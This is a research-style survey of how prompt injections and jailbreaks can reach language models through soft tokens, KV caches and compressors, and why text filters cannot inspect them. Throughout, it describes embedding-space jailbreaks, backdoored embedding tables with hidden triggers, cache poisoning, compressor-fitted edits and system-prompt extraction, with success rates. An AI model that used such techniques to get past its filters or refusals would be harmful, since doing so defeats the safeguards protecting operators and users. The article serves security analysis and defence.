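# Prompt injection and jailbreaks through compressed embeddings

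## What is a compressed embedding, and why can a text filter not read it?

A compressed embedding is a vector, or a short sequence of vectors, that replaces a longer text in the input of a large language model (a neural network that continues a text by predicting one small piece at a time). Developers compress text because long inputs take a lot of computation. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all such models, the computation needed to relate every piece of the input to every other piece grows with the square of the input's length. An assistant that answers questions about a company's files may retrieve ten documents for one question and use most of its computation to read them. Replacing each document with a few vectors reduces that computation.

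The same assistants often rely on text filters for security. A text filter is a classifier, rule or model that checks text and blocks anything identified as harmful or injected. These filters guard against prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override the user's task. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. Researchers measure both by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They define that goal separately in each study, so rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

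### From characters to vectors

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces its compressor with the example of a 2,572-character document. A tokenizer splits the document into 512 tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Each number selects a row of an embedding table. That row is a vector called the token's embedding, so the same token always gets the same embedding. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models common in this research, each embedding contains 4,096 numbers.

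The 512 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in which each position draws on the positions before it (this is attention). After the last layer the model multiplies the final position's vector $h_t$ by an output matrix and gets a probability for every possible next token. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, write this step as

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{\text{out}}).$$

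A text filter normally works at the start of this path, on the characters or on the tokens, which can be converted back to text without loss. Many systems also filter the model's answer. Turning tokens into embeddings does not by itself hide the text, because the embedding table has a finite number of rows (128,256 for the Llama 3 models) and anyone who has the table can look up a vector and recover its exact token.

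That lookup does not work for soft tokens, which are vectors placed in the model's input that need not match any row of the table. The layers do the same arithmetic on any vector, wherever it came from. A soft token can also, in theory, hold far more information than an ordinary token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues calculate that a vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers has a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries about 17. One vector could therefore hold roughly 1,931 tokens in theory.

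Ge and colleagues' compressor turns the 512 tokens into 128 such vectors, which the model receives instead of the document. A filter at this point has no text to read, and a tokenizer cannot convert the vectors back into text because they do not correspond to token IDs in any vocabulary. Using a second language model as the filter does not help much either, unless someone has fitted the vectors to that model too. Yun and Kim (2026) point out in *IterCOMP* that soft prompts are typically tuned to one specific model, and updating that model means retraining them.

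### How soft compressors work and what they learn

Soft compression replaces a long text with a smaller set of soft tokens. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, did this one prompt at a time. For a prompt $x_h$ they searched for a block of $n$ vectors $\theta_n$ after which the model would continue in the same way as after the prompt itself:

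$$\min_{\theta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid x_h)\,\|\,q(x\mid\theta_n)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a possible continuation, $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities with the prompt and with the vectors, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities differs from the other. Each prompt took one to four hours to compress on a GPU. As the number of vectors shrank, details were lost before general themes. When a passage about Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris, was compressed into a single vector, little remained beyond a higher probability for "Frank", "of" and "France".

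Later designs train a network once and then produce the vectors for any new text in a single pass. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) inserts one or more "gist" tokens between an instruction and the material it applies to, and blocks everything after the gist tokens from attending to anything before them, so the instruction can affect the output only through the gist positions. Training is otherwise ordinary instruction tuning. The method compressed instructions by up to 26 times. On the hardest test set, of hand-written instructions about 26 tokens long, the compressed version of LLaMA-7B won 45.8% of comparisons with an uncompressed control, as scored by a judge model, where 50% would be parity.

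*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoCompressors, which handle long documents. The model reads a segment of up to 2,048 tokens, outputs 50 summary vectors, and starts the next segment with all the summary vectors so far. It is trained on plain next-token prediction over the whole document, which rewards vectors that help predict what comes later. The vectors still lose a good deal of information. In the Llama-2 version, 4,096 tokens compressed into 100 vectors helped prediction about as much as 512 tokens of plain text.

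Ge and colleagues built the In-context Autoencoder, or ICAE, from two copies of the same model. The encoder copy carries a small trainable add-on of about 1% extra parameters. It reads the text followed by 128 memory tokens, and its outputs at those positions become the "memory slots". The decoder is the original model, unchanged. Training starts with reconstruction, in which the decoder has to restore the text from the slots. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, state this objective in a general form:

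$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid Z,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad Z=f_{\text{enc}}(D),\quad |Z|\ll L.$$

The encoder $f_{\text{enc}}$ turns the document $D$, with tokens $t_1$ to $t_L$, into a much smaller set of vectors $Z$. The loss is low when the decoder, given $Z$ and the document's earlier tokens, puts high probability on the actual next token.

Training on reconstruction alone works poorly. *ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) reached near-perfect reconstruction of short texts at 16-fold compression, but the decoder tended to recite the whole context when the task was to extract something from it. In a starker case, Liu and colleagues compressed a naval officer's biography and told the model to disregard it and output a given random string. The model recited the biography instead, although it complied when the biography was in plain text. In the compressed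 case, its attention concentrated on the compressed vectors at the expense of the instruction. The published attention maps come from one document, so they show that this can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

For this reason most compressors mix objectives. ICAE adds continuation (predicting the text that follows the compressed part) and then fine-tunes on prompts and responses about the compressed text. ARC-Encoder alternates reconstruction with continuation. Its architecture also differs from ICAE's. The encoder averages neighbouring positions in its last attention layer, which shortens a text by a fixed factor, typically 4 or 8. A small projector then maps the result into the decoder's input space. One encoder can serve several unmodified decoders, each with its own projector.

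The most extreme compression comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The search index already holds one embedding per document. *xRAG* (2024) reuses that embedding as the document's only representation. A two-layer projector, the only part that is trained, maps it into the model's input space, so a document of about 175 tokens becomes one soft token. The projector is trained first to make the document recoverable from the vector, then on question answering, with an extra KL term that pulls the model's answers towards those it gives with the full text. Across six tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 36.5 without documents, 43.6 with their text and 42.5 with the single vector. Mistral-7B did worse with the vector on questions that require reasoning over the document.

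Other retrieval compressors use a few more vectors. PISCO, which *CLaRa* (2025) describes among its predecessors, uses several memory tokens per document and trains the encoder and decoder together. SeleCom, by Liu and colleagues, reads the user's question along with the document and keeps only what is relevant to the question. This improves accuracy, but the system must compress each document again for every question, whereas xRAG can compute its vectors once and store them.

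### Hard compression keeps the words

Hard compression shortens a text by deleting or rewriting words, so the result is still text. LLMLingua drops tokens that a small language model can easily predict. Its successor, LLMLingua-2, trains a classifier to mark each token as keep or discard. *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Verma, 2024) explains that RECOMP either picks out the relevant sentences or writes a summary. The output can be ungrammatical, and a summary may omit a phrase that a text filter would have flagged, but the filter can still read the same text as the model.

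The drawback is a modest compression ratio. In the Mistral-7B comparison in *xRAG*, LLMLingua cut the 175-token documents to 99 or 61 tokens and averaged 38.0 and 37.5 respectively, while the single vector averaged 42.5. Anyone who cares mainly about cost and accuracy therefore has a reason to choose the embedding, which a text filter cannot read.

### KV caches and latent memory

Vectors also carry context in systems that contain no compressor at all. When a transformer reads a token, every layer computes a key and a value from it. Later tokens match themselves against the keys and take in a weighted mix of the values. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains, the model need not recompute them for each new token. A soft token enters the model once, at the bottom of the stack, whereas a KV cache supplies vectors to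 every layer. (Gist tokens straddle the two forms, since what the system saves from them is their keys and values.)

"Compressed" refers to the number of positions the model has to attend to, and the stored vectors can be far bigger than the text they replace. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the cache size for a model with 36 layers as 2 (a key and a value) × 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers per head × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, per token. At that rate, the 512-token document takes 72 MiB as a cache. It takes 1 MiB as 128 soft tokens of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, and about 2.5 kilobytes as plain characters.

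Latent memory is context that a system keeps between steps, sessions or agents as vectors or KV caches instead of text. KV caches usually serve a single session, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), while trained memory vectors can survive across sessions and alter later behaviour. Latent memory differs from what *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls token-level memory, whose units a person can see and edit.

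A latent handoff passes such states from one model or agent to another. In Zou and colleagues' system, each agent reasons in vectors and hands its KV cache to the next. Only the last agent writes text, so a filter has no messages between agents to inspect. They report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with single models or text-based teams, and at least four times the speed of text-based teams. Liu (2026) surveys eighteen such methods in *Beyond tokens* and counts readability as the one decisive advantage that natural language retains. Text rendered as an image also reaches the model as vectors, through a channel that Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat as lossy compression in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*

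### A vector that matches no word

A text filter can fail even if we first translate each soft token into the word with the closest embedding. A model small enough to check by hand shows how.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words and embeddings have two dimensions: "keep" is (1, 0), "delete" is (0, 1) and "file" is (−1, 0). The model makes a single decision, whether to delete something, and its decision depends only on the second coordinate $y$:

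$$P(\text{deletion})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(y-0.5)}}.$$

On words, the model behaves well. A soft token at (0.8, 0.6), which lies between "keep" and "delete", gives a different picture:

| Input | Vector | Distance from the soft token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.7% |
| delete | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 99.3% |
| file | (−1, 0) | 1.90 | 0.7% |
| soft token | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 73.1% |

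The nearest word is "keep", but the model will probably delete. Doubling the vector to (1.6, 1.2) leaves "keep" as the nearest word and raises the probability of deletion to 99.9%. The same mismatch occurs throughout the infinite region where the first coordinate is larger than the second and the second is above 0.5. It occurs because nearest-word translation uses both coordinates, while the model's behaviour depends only on the second. A space of 4,096 dimensions has much more room for such mismatches.

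*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Large. The researchers trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while pulling each prompt towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, using 62 such texts. On a movie-review task, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the words nearest to the prompt's vectors had 98% overlap with the unrelated text. Overlap was at least 86% on all five tasks. Prompts were easier to disguise this way in larger models. These prompts came from a deliberate search with full access to the model. An ordinary compressor is not trained to produce misleading vectors, but it is not trained to make the nearest words truthful either.

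The toy model's decision depends on its second coordinate. Real models also have directions on which a decision depends, and one that matters a great deal for jailbreaks is the refusal direction. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, and the refusal direction is a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests separate. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) finds it with a simple classifier. Using the activation $h$ at the last token of each request, the paper fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$ predicts whether the model refuses, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of the toy model. It uses $w$ as the refusal direction, so $w^{\top}h$ measures how strongly an input pushes the model towards refusal.

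Nguyen and Lin argue that training does not reward compressors for preserving this quantity, because the only objective is reconstruction. ICAE and ARC-Encoder, however, also train on continuation and on downstream tasks. None of those objectives contains a term for refusal, so the argument mostly holds.

### What a decoder can recover

Although a text filter cannot read the vectors, they can in principle be turned back into words. A compressor trained on reconstruction comes with a decoder that can do this, and a defender could use it as a check. Ge and colleagues restored texts of up to about 300 tokens almost perfectly from 128 slots. Zhuang and colleagues cite a text compressor, C3, that decodes with 98% accuracy at 20-fold compression.

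Decoders don't always recover the original text from a compressed embedding, and some of the errors could matter for security. ICAE makes mistakes like those of a person recalling a text, such as restoring "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves". Its restored text scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for ordinary 512-token texts, but only 0.2 for random text. If recovery also fails on the strings of odd characters that some attacks use, the decoded text would lack what a filter most needs to detect the attack. Single-vector systems such as xRAG aim to recover a paraphrase rather than the exact text.

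Even recovering a vector's text exactly does not show how the vector will affect the model. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B restored on average 1,438 tokens without an error. They then put such vectors in front of the original text in several models and tested them on ordinary benchmark questions. Accuracy dropped moderately on multiple-choice questions and collapsed almost entirely when the models had to write out their answers, even though the vector decoded to the same words that followed it.

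## Who can place adversarial vectors in a model's context, and what does that gain them?

The misleading vectors described so far came from researchers who could set every number in them. Attackers outside a laboratory usually have less control. Some can only write text that a system later compresses. Others can supply a vector or a component that produces vectors, such as a compressor or a model. A few can write to the caches and memory inside the serving infrastructure.

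### Text that a system later compresses

Anyone who can publish a web page, send an email or comment on a code repository can put text in front of an assistant. If the assistant compresses what it reads, a compressor turns the attacker's text into vectors, which the attacker can influence only through the wording.

As of late 2026, the best-documented commercial path of this kind uses KV caches rather than soft compressors. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that production serving systems already move KV caches between machines and reuse them across requests, and that companies are starting to offer hosted KV cache transfer between different models. One model reads the text, and a mapper (a learned function) converts its KV cache into a form that a second model can use. The attraction is that this is faster than having the second model read the text itself.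 The mapper in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) was 2.7 to 25 times faster, and it kept 73–98% of the second model's accuracy on the four best pairs of models.

Baser and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose main model has had safety testing and training against prompt injection. To save money, the assistant has a cheaper model read a bug report and a linked web page, and that model returns its KV cache instead of a summary. The main model then writes the fix without reading the page. Whoever wrote the page has thus put vectors into the main model's context with access only to the page.

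Text can also affect a cache that the system later reuses for someone else. Some systems store a passage's keys and values and reuse them wherever the passage reappears. These depend on the text that came before the passage when the model first read it, and *HijackKV* (2026) exploits this by putting an optimised string before the passage. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) gets a similar effect with reasoning written in ordinary language, and the attacker only needs to be able to send text and read replies.

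Longer-lived compressed memory would widen this kind of access. Baseten, which hosts models, is working on a compressed working memory for models that accumulate knowledge across conversations. A text-only attacker's gain from any of these systems depends on whether a planted instruction survives compression.

### Vectors and components from outside

Several widely available serving programs let a client send vectors instead of text. *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes this feature in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. A client can send vectors as the whole prompt or as part of any message in a chat, including the system message, where operators normally put their own instructions. The operator has to switch the feature on, and vLLM's developers advise doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. They do not discuss how correctly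 shaped vectors might affect the model's behavior.

Two NVIDIA products support prompt embeddings, and AWS supports them on its own chips. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests using them when another system, such as a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the vectors. Those vectors may come from documents that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

These programs differ in how they handle a request that contains both text and vectors. In a chat request, vLLM inserts the vectors among the text at the positions the client chose. NVIDIA describes its Dynamo and NIM products in separate guides, both titled *Prompt Embeddings*. Dynamo uses the vectors and ignores the text, so a filter in front of the server that checked only the text field would check words the model never receives. NIM does not allow both in one request.

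NVIDIA presents the feature as a privacy measure in both guides, because the server never receives the user's text. The privacy gain is small if the client takes its vectors from the model's embedding table, as the worked example for NIM does, because anyone with that table can look up the tokens. An operator could use the same lookup to recover honest clients' text for a filter, but it would fail on the soft tokens an attacker would send.

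Since late 2025, four security advisories have dealt with vector inputs to vLLM:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a malformed vector file that could corrupt the server's memory, crash it and possibly let the sender run code on it. Its severity score is 8.8 out of 10.
- According to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first fix only switched the feature off by default, so an attacker could still crash any server whose operator had switched it on.
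- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) covers a request made up only of vectors, which shut down the whole server when it ran certain models.
- Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* explains how several vector parts sent at once could get past an earlier safeguard. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

All four treat the vector as a file that might break the program, so a well-formed vector that makes the model ignore its instructions would not count as a vulnerability under any of them.

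An attacker can also supply vectors indirectly, by publishing them for other people to load. Operators have good reasons to want trained vectors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications revealed their hidden system prompts under attack. They propose a soft prompt that keeps the model's attention on the instruction not to leak. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) proposes small trained caches that stand in for long documents. One party could train such a cache and another could load it. Both are research proposals, not evidence that people already exchange soft prompts or trained caches in any quantity.

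People exchange whole models, and a model file includes its embedding table. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) note that one user's unofficial smaller version of Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads in March 2024. Users must also trust whoever supplies a compressor, a mapper, or the source model in a cache transfer. Baser and colleagues treat an attacker-controlled source model as a separate threat.

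### Write access to caches and memory

The most privileged attacker changes vectors where the system stores or moves them. vLLM's *Security* guide describes all traffic between the machines of one deployment, including KV caches, as unencrypted and insecure by default. Its developers tell operators to put those machines on an isolated network. Without that isolation, an attacker on the network who managed to alter a cache in transit could set keys and values at every layer of the model, which is more control than a soft token gives.

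Sharing a server with other customers doesn't normally let an attacker place vectors in their context. In ordinary prefix caching, vLLM reuses a cached block only for requests that begin with the same content, so an attacker can't put different content in another customer's prompt. The attacker may still be able to tell whether another customer has already sent a particular prompt, because the reply to a cached prompt starts sooner.

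Images and audio are an exception because a client may label a media file with an identifier it chooses. If two clients use the same identifier for different files, vLLM uses the first client's file for both. An attacker who guessed an identifier before its owner used it could place the vectors of an image of the attacker's choice in the owner's request. vLLM's developers recommend long random identifiers and a secret value for each customer that separates the customers' prefix caches.

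An attacker with broader access may have better options than adversarial vectors. vLLM also keeps compiled code and downloaded files in directories on disk and loads them without checking whether anyone has altered them, so an attacker who can write to those directories may be able to run any program on the server. Changing vectors makes more sense for an attacker with narrow access, for example to a memory store that several agents share or a cache service that another company runs. Authenticating the stored vectors is the natural defence against that attacker.

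### Why control of vectors is stronger than control of words

Suppose an attacker wants a model to begin its reply with a particular phrase. Let $L$ be a loss that falls as the phrase becomes more likely, and let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to one input vector $e$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(e+\delta)\approx L(e)+g\cdot\delta.$$

If the attacker can set the vector freely, the best change of a given length is in the direction $-g$. Any other change of the same length helps the attacker less, in proportion to the cosine of its angle to $-g$. The attacker computes the gradient, takes a small step along $-g$, and repeats, updating all the input vectors at once.

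An attacker limited to words can't take that step, because they can only use vectors from the rows of the embedding table. The standard method for attacking with words is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements, runs the model to see which ones help, keeps the best, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the search space for a 20-token string contains about $10^{102}$ possibilities.

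An idealised example gives a sense of how coarse the available directions are. Take a space of 4,096 dimensions, a desired direction, and 128,000 token vectors pointing in random directions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a standard bound on the cosine $R$ between a fixed and a random direction in $H$ dimensions:

$$\Pr\{|R|\ge t\}\le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}.$$

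Multiplying by the number of tokens bounds how many of them we should expect to reach a cosine of $t$. The bound falls to one token at

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2\times128{,}000)}{4095}}\approx 0.078.$$

The best-aligned token has a cosine of about 0.08 at most, and typically nearer 0.07, which is an angle of more than 85 degrees. A step in that token's direction reduces the loss by less than a tenth as much as a step of the same length by the free vector. The chance that any of the 128,000 tokens reaches a cosine of 0.09 is below 2%.

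In real embeddings, words with related meanings point in related directions, not random ones. Replacing a token also moves the vector so far that the approximation above may no longer hold, and an attacker can combine many tokens. The example explains why searching over words is slow, but it doesn't imply that attacks with words will succeed a tenth as often.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, proposed embedding-space attacks as a threat to open models, which an attacker can download and run with full access to the weights. The attacker optimises input vectors, without changing the weights, until the model starts an affirmative answer to a harmful request. On Llama2-7b-chat, the attack triggered an affirmative opening every time, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. They described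 this as several orders of magnitude faster than attacks with words. The success rate counts only the openings, and some of the replies degenerated into a repeated phrase.

Their follow-up study, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), extended the attack to Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, all with about 7 billion parameters. With vectors optimised separately for each request, the attack succeeded at some point during optimisation for 100% of requests on nearly every model and setting. The lowest figure was 99.4%, for a single vector on Vicuna. This count is generous because one success among many attempts is enough. The study also identified failures by looking for refusal phrases, so an answer could count as a success without being correct or useful.

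They then tested whether a model retains material it has been trained to forget, or "unlearn", using a public version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. Optimised vectors raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. Sampling 100 answers to each question without optimised vectors recovered 27.8%, so most of the recovery did not require vector access. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model learns and then unlearns, the attack raised the overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to between 0.49 and 0.54.

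In SOS, Yang, Backes and colleagues turned the same optimisation into an attack on other people. The attacker optimises a vector, writes it into the embedding table as the embedding of some ordinary token, and republishes the model. The model behaves exactly as before until that token appears in the input. In the jailbreak test the attacker used ten harmful requests for training and 100 others for evaluation:

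| Model | SOS, one altered vector | GCG, words only |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 60% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 30% |

Five altered vectors raised the rate on Llama 2 to 88%. The comparison favours SOS in one respect, because its attacker can modify the model file and the GCG attacker can't. SOS also offers a different way around a text filter, because the text contains the trigger token but doesn't show that its vector has been changed. A defence that removes out-of-place words caught 99% of triggers when the attacker chose an odd character, but as few as 3% when the trigger was a natural-looking word of thanks.

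### What has changed since

Schwinn and colleagues (2024) added new vectors after the request and left the request's own embeddings unchanged to avoid damaging the quality of the reply. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), Li, Fung and colleagues altered the request's embeddings, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. They found that the earlier caution was mostly unnecessary, and most replies stayed on topic. Every altered vector still had its original token as its nearest neighbour, so translating the vectors back into words reproduced the request exactly. A language-model judge rated the attack more successful than GCG, Schwinn and colleagues' method and a third attack, on four models and two benchmarks.

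This makes nearest-word translation look like an even weaker defence than it did in the toy model, where the decoded word was wrong. Here the decoded text is the true request, but the model no longer refuses it. An exact comparison with the embedding table would still expose the change, since the altered vectors match no row, but it would also flag every legitimate soft token.

Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, identify embedding dimensions that are sensitive to harmful content and weaken them with a linear transformation to bypass refusals. They report an average success rate of 88.61% on five open models, and 77.39% on models with extra safety training. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack during deployment that changes the embeddings of high-risk tokens after the lookup and before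 the model's layers. The stored weights and the user's text stay the same, so verifying the model file would not reveal the attack.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how durable these attacks are. *Depth Charge* (2026) describes embedding-level attacks as stronger than attacks with words but fragile where safety training covers the embedding level, and attacks the model's attention heads instead. Zhang and Yuan's 77.39% suggests that the training they tested doesn't cover that level well. Neither result establishes how well a model trained specifically against adversarial vectors would resist them.

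### Why not just fine-tune the model?

Anyone who can compute these gradients has the weights, and could instead train the model to stop refusing. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024, and vectors had a modest advantage. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave an 88.8% success rate on unseen requests. An optimised set of vectors matched that after 30 steps, reached 93.6% after 90, and used a quarter of the memory. Someone who wants harmful answers from a model on their own computer can therefore get them with fewer computing resources by using vectors, but could also get them by fine-tuning.

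The objection is much weaker when the attacker and the victim run separate copies of the model. An attacker who has a public model's weights can fine-tune their own copy, but this does not change the weights on an operator's server. If that server accepts vectors, however, the attacker can optimise them on an identical copy and then send them.

A jailbreak also gains the attacker little in this case, since they could get the same harmful answer from their own copy of the model. They would gain more from what only the operator's deployment has, such as tools, customers' files and a confidential system prompt. The closest measurement is a prompt-stealing test in SOS, where one altered vector made the models reveal 96 to 100 of 100 short hidden instructions word for word. On longer, realistic prompts, the overlap was 0.683 for Vicuna-7B, where 1 would be a perfect copy. The other embedding-space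 studies measured harmful answers or forgotten facts, so they provide little direct evidence about whether an optimised vector can make an agent misuse its tools.

### Vectors rarely transfer between models

A more serious limit is that vector attacks usually work only on the model the attacker optimised them for. Text attacks can transfer, and strings optimised with GCG on small open models have worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT and Claude.

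Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a set of weights. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix that cancels out in the product. An attack on the input $x$ must affect both networks equally, but adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

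If $Q$ is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network keeps only a fraction of its effect on the second, equal to the cosine between $w$ and $Qw$. The geometry is the same as for the 128,000 tokens, but here it hurts the attacker. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine has an average size of about 0.012, and half the time it is negative, so the attack pushes the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues also tested transfer between real models, which are not random rotations of one another. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight language models and tried them on other models with vectors of the same size. The transferred prompts mostly did not increase harmful output, but some did work between models with closely aligned representations. SOS reports one possible example, a jailbreak vector from Vicuna-7B that succeeded 96 times out of 100 on Llama, the model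 from which Vicuna descends. This is weak evidence of transfer, though, because the original Llama had little refusal training to overcome.

Lack of transfer protects closed models fairly well against vectors made on other models, and their interfaces usually accept text rather than vectors. It protects a server running a public model much less, because the attacker can optimise vectors on the same model. Evidence is mixed on whether text-only attacks on reused caches transfer. *HijackKV* reports robust transfer for strings optimised on Llama-3.1-8B, but the later *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* found that HijackKV lost effectiveness in every cross-model setting it tested.

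Mappers may weaken the protection further. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned, and developers fit a mapper to align them. An attacker who controls the source model can therefore use the operator's own mapper to carry the attack to the other model. Attacks of this type succeeded in all 24 combinations of models and mappers that Baser and colleagues tested, and the attacker did not need to know the mapper's weights.

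## Do planted instructions survive when a document is compressed?

An attacker who can only publish text has little control over the vectors a compressor makes from it. *CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planted instructions on two soft compressors. Ordinary commands had almost no effect on the model's answers. Edits fitted to the compressor had a large effect, though much of it may have come from destroying information the model needed rather than from getting an instruction through.

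Their *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (2025) appears to be a retitled rewrite of that paper, since it has the same four authors in the same order and the same central claim. It presents a new attack, COMA, which the attacker develops on substitute compressors and models without access to the real ones. COMA succeeded 71% of the time on average across three tasks and six compressors, compared with 21% for the strongest earlier method. These are the newest overall figures, but they don't show how soft compression differs from hard. The November 2025 version of *CompressionAttack* reports separate results for each.

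### Ordinary commands and fitted edits

The two soft compressors were ICAE, running on Mistral-7B, and AutoCompressors, running on Llama-2-7B. In the product test, the model chose the best of five products based on their compressed descriptions. Promotion succeeded if the model switched to the attacker's product, and suppression succeeded if it abandoned its original choice. In the question-answering test, the attacker altered a Wikipedia passage but not the question, and any incorrect answer counted as a successful attack.

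The ordinary attacks added a command to the text, such as a plain request to choose a particular product. Liu and colleagues also tried JudgeDeceiver, an earlier method that optimises a string against the main model. Their own attack, SoftCom, works on the compressor instead. It changes the input until the compressor's output $h$ points in the same direction as $h_{\text{target}}$, the compressed form of a text the attacker chose, or away from $h_{\text{base}}$, the compressed form of the original:

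$$\min\big[-\cos(h,h_{\text{target}})\big]\quad\text{or}\quad\min\,\cos(h,h_{\text{base}}).$$

The product test uses the first objective and the question-answering test uses the second. These are the success rates, with ranges where there were two versions of SoftCom:

| Attack | Products, ICAE | Products, AutoCompressors | Questions, ICAE | Questions, AutoCompressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 10% | 16% | 37% |
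| Planted command | 11% | 11% | 18% | 44% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 15% | 18% | 32% | 51% |
| SoftCom, promotion | 35–46% | 38–40% | – | – |
| SoftCom, suppression | 96% | 80–83% | – | – |
| SoftCom, wrong answer | – | – | 73–86% | 89–98% |

A planted command raised the success rate in the product test by only one to three percentage points. SoftCom averaged 65% in that test and 87% in question answering. Its average of about 40% for promotion alone is the fairer comparison, because the 65% also includes suppression, while a planted command is meant to make the model choose a product.

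Liu and colleagues did not show that compression removed the planted commands. They did not report how often the same models obeyed the same commands in uncompressed text, so the models may have ignored them anyway. The commands may also have survived in the vectors, since ICAE can restore short texts almost perfectly, but Liu and colleagues did not decode the vectors to check. Soft tokens can carry instructions that a model follows, as gist tokens do. One plausible explanation, though only a guess, is that ICAE's training teaches the model to restore the text in its memory slots or answer questions about it, and not to follow orders in it.

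### Why suppression is easier than promotion

A lossy compressor has to discard some information, and an attacker who wants to suppress a product only needs it to discard the product's advantages. Many different compressed vectors would achieve this, including ones that no longer describe any product clearly. To promote a product, the attacker needs vectors that lead the model to conclude that the product is better than the other four.

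Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack destroyed all the information about the products, so that the model chose among the five at random. It would abandon its original choice 80% of the time and land on the attacker's product 20% of the time. SoftCom's suppression rate on AutoCompressors was 80–83%, about what random choice would give. The promotion rates of 35–46% are well above 20%, so they are better evidence that the edits steered the model. (Real models don't choose uniformly when they lack information, so the 20% is only a rough yardstick.)

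Empty replies could also explain the 96% suppression rate on ICAE, which is higher than random choice would give. Liu and colleagues noticed that Mistral-7B sometimes ended its reply without producing an answer. They added a direct question to the end of the prompt, which made this less common but did not eliminate it. Under their definition, an empty reply would count as successful suppression because the model has not named its original choice. It would also count as a wrong answer in the question-answering test, but it could not count as promotion.

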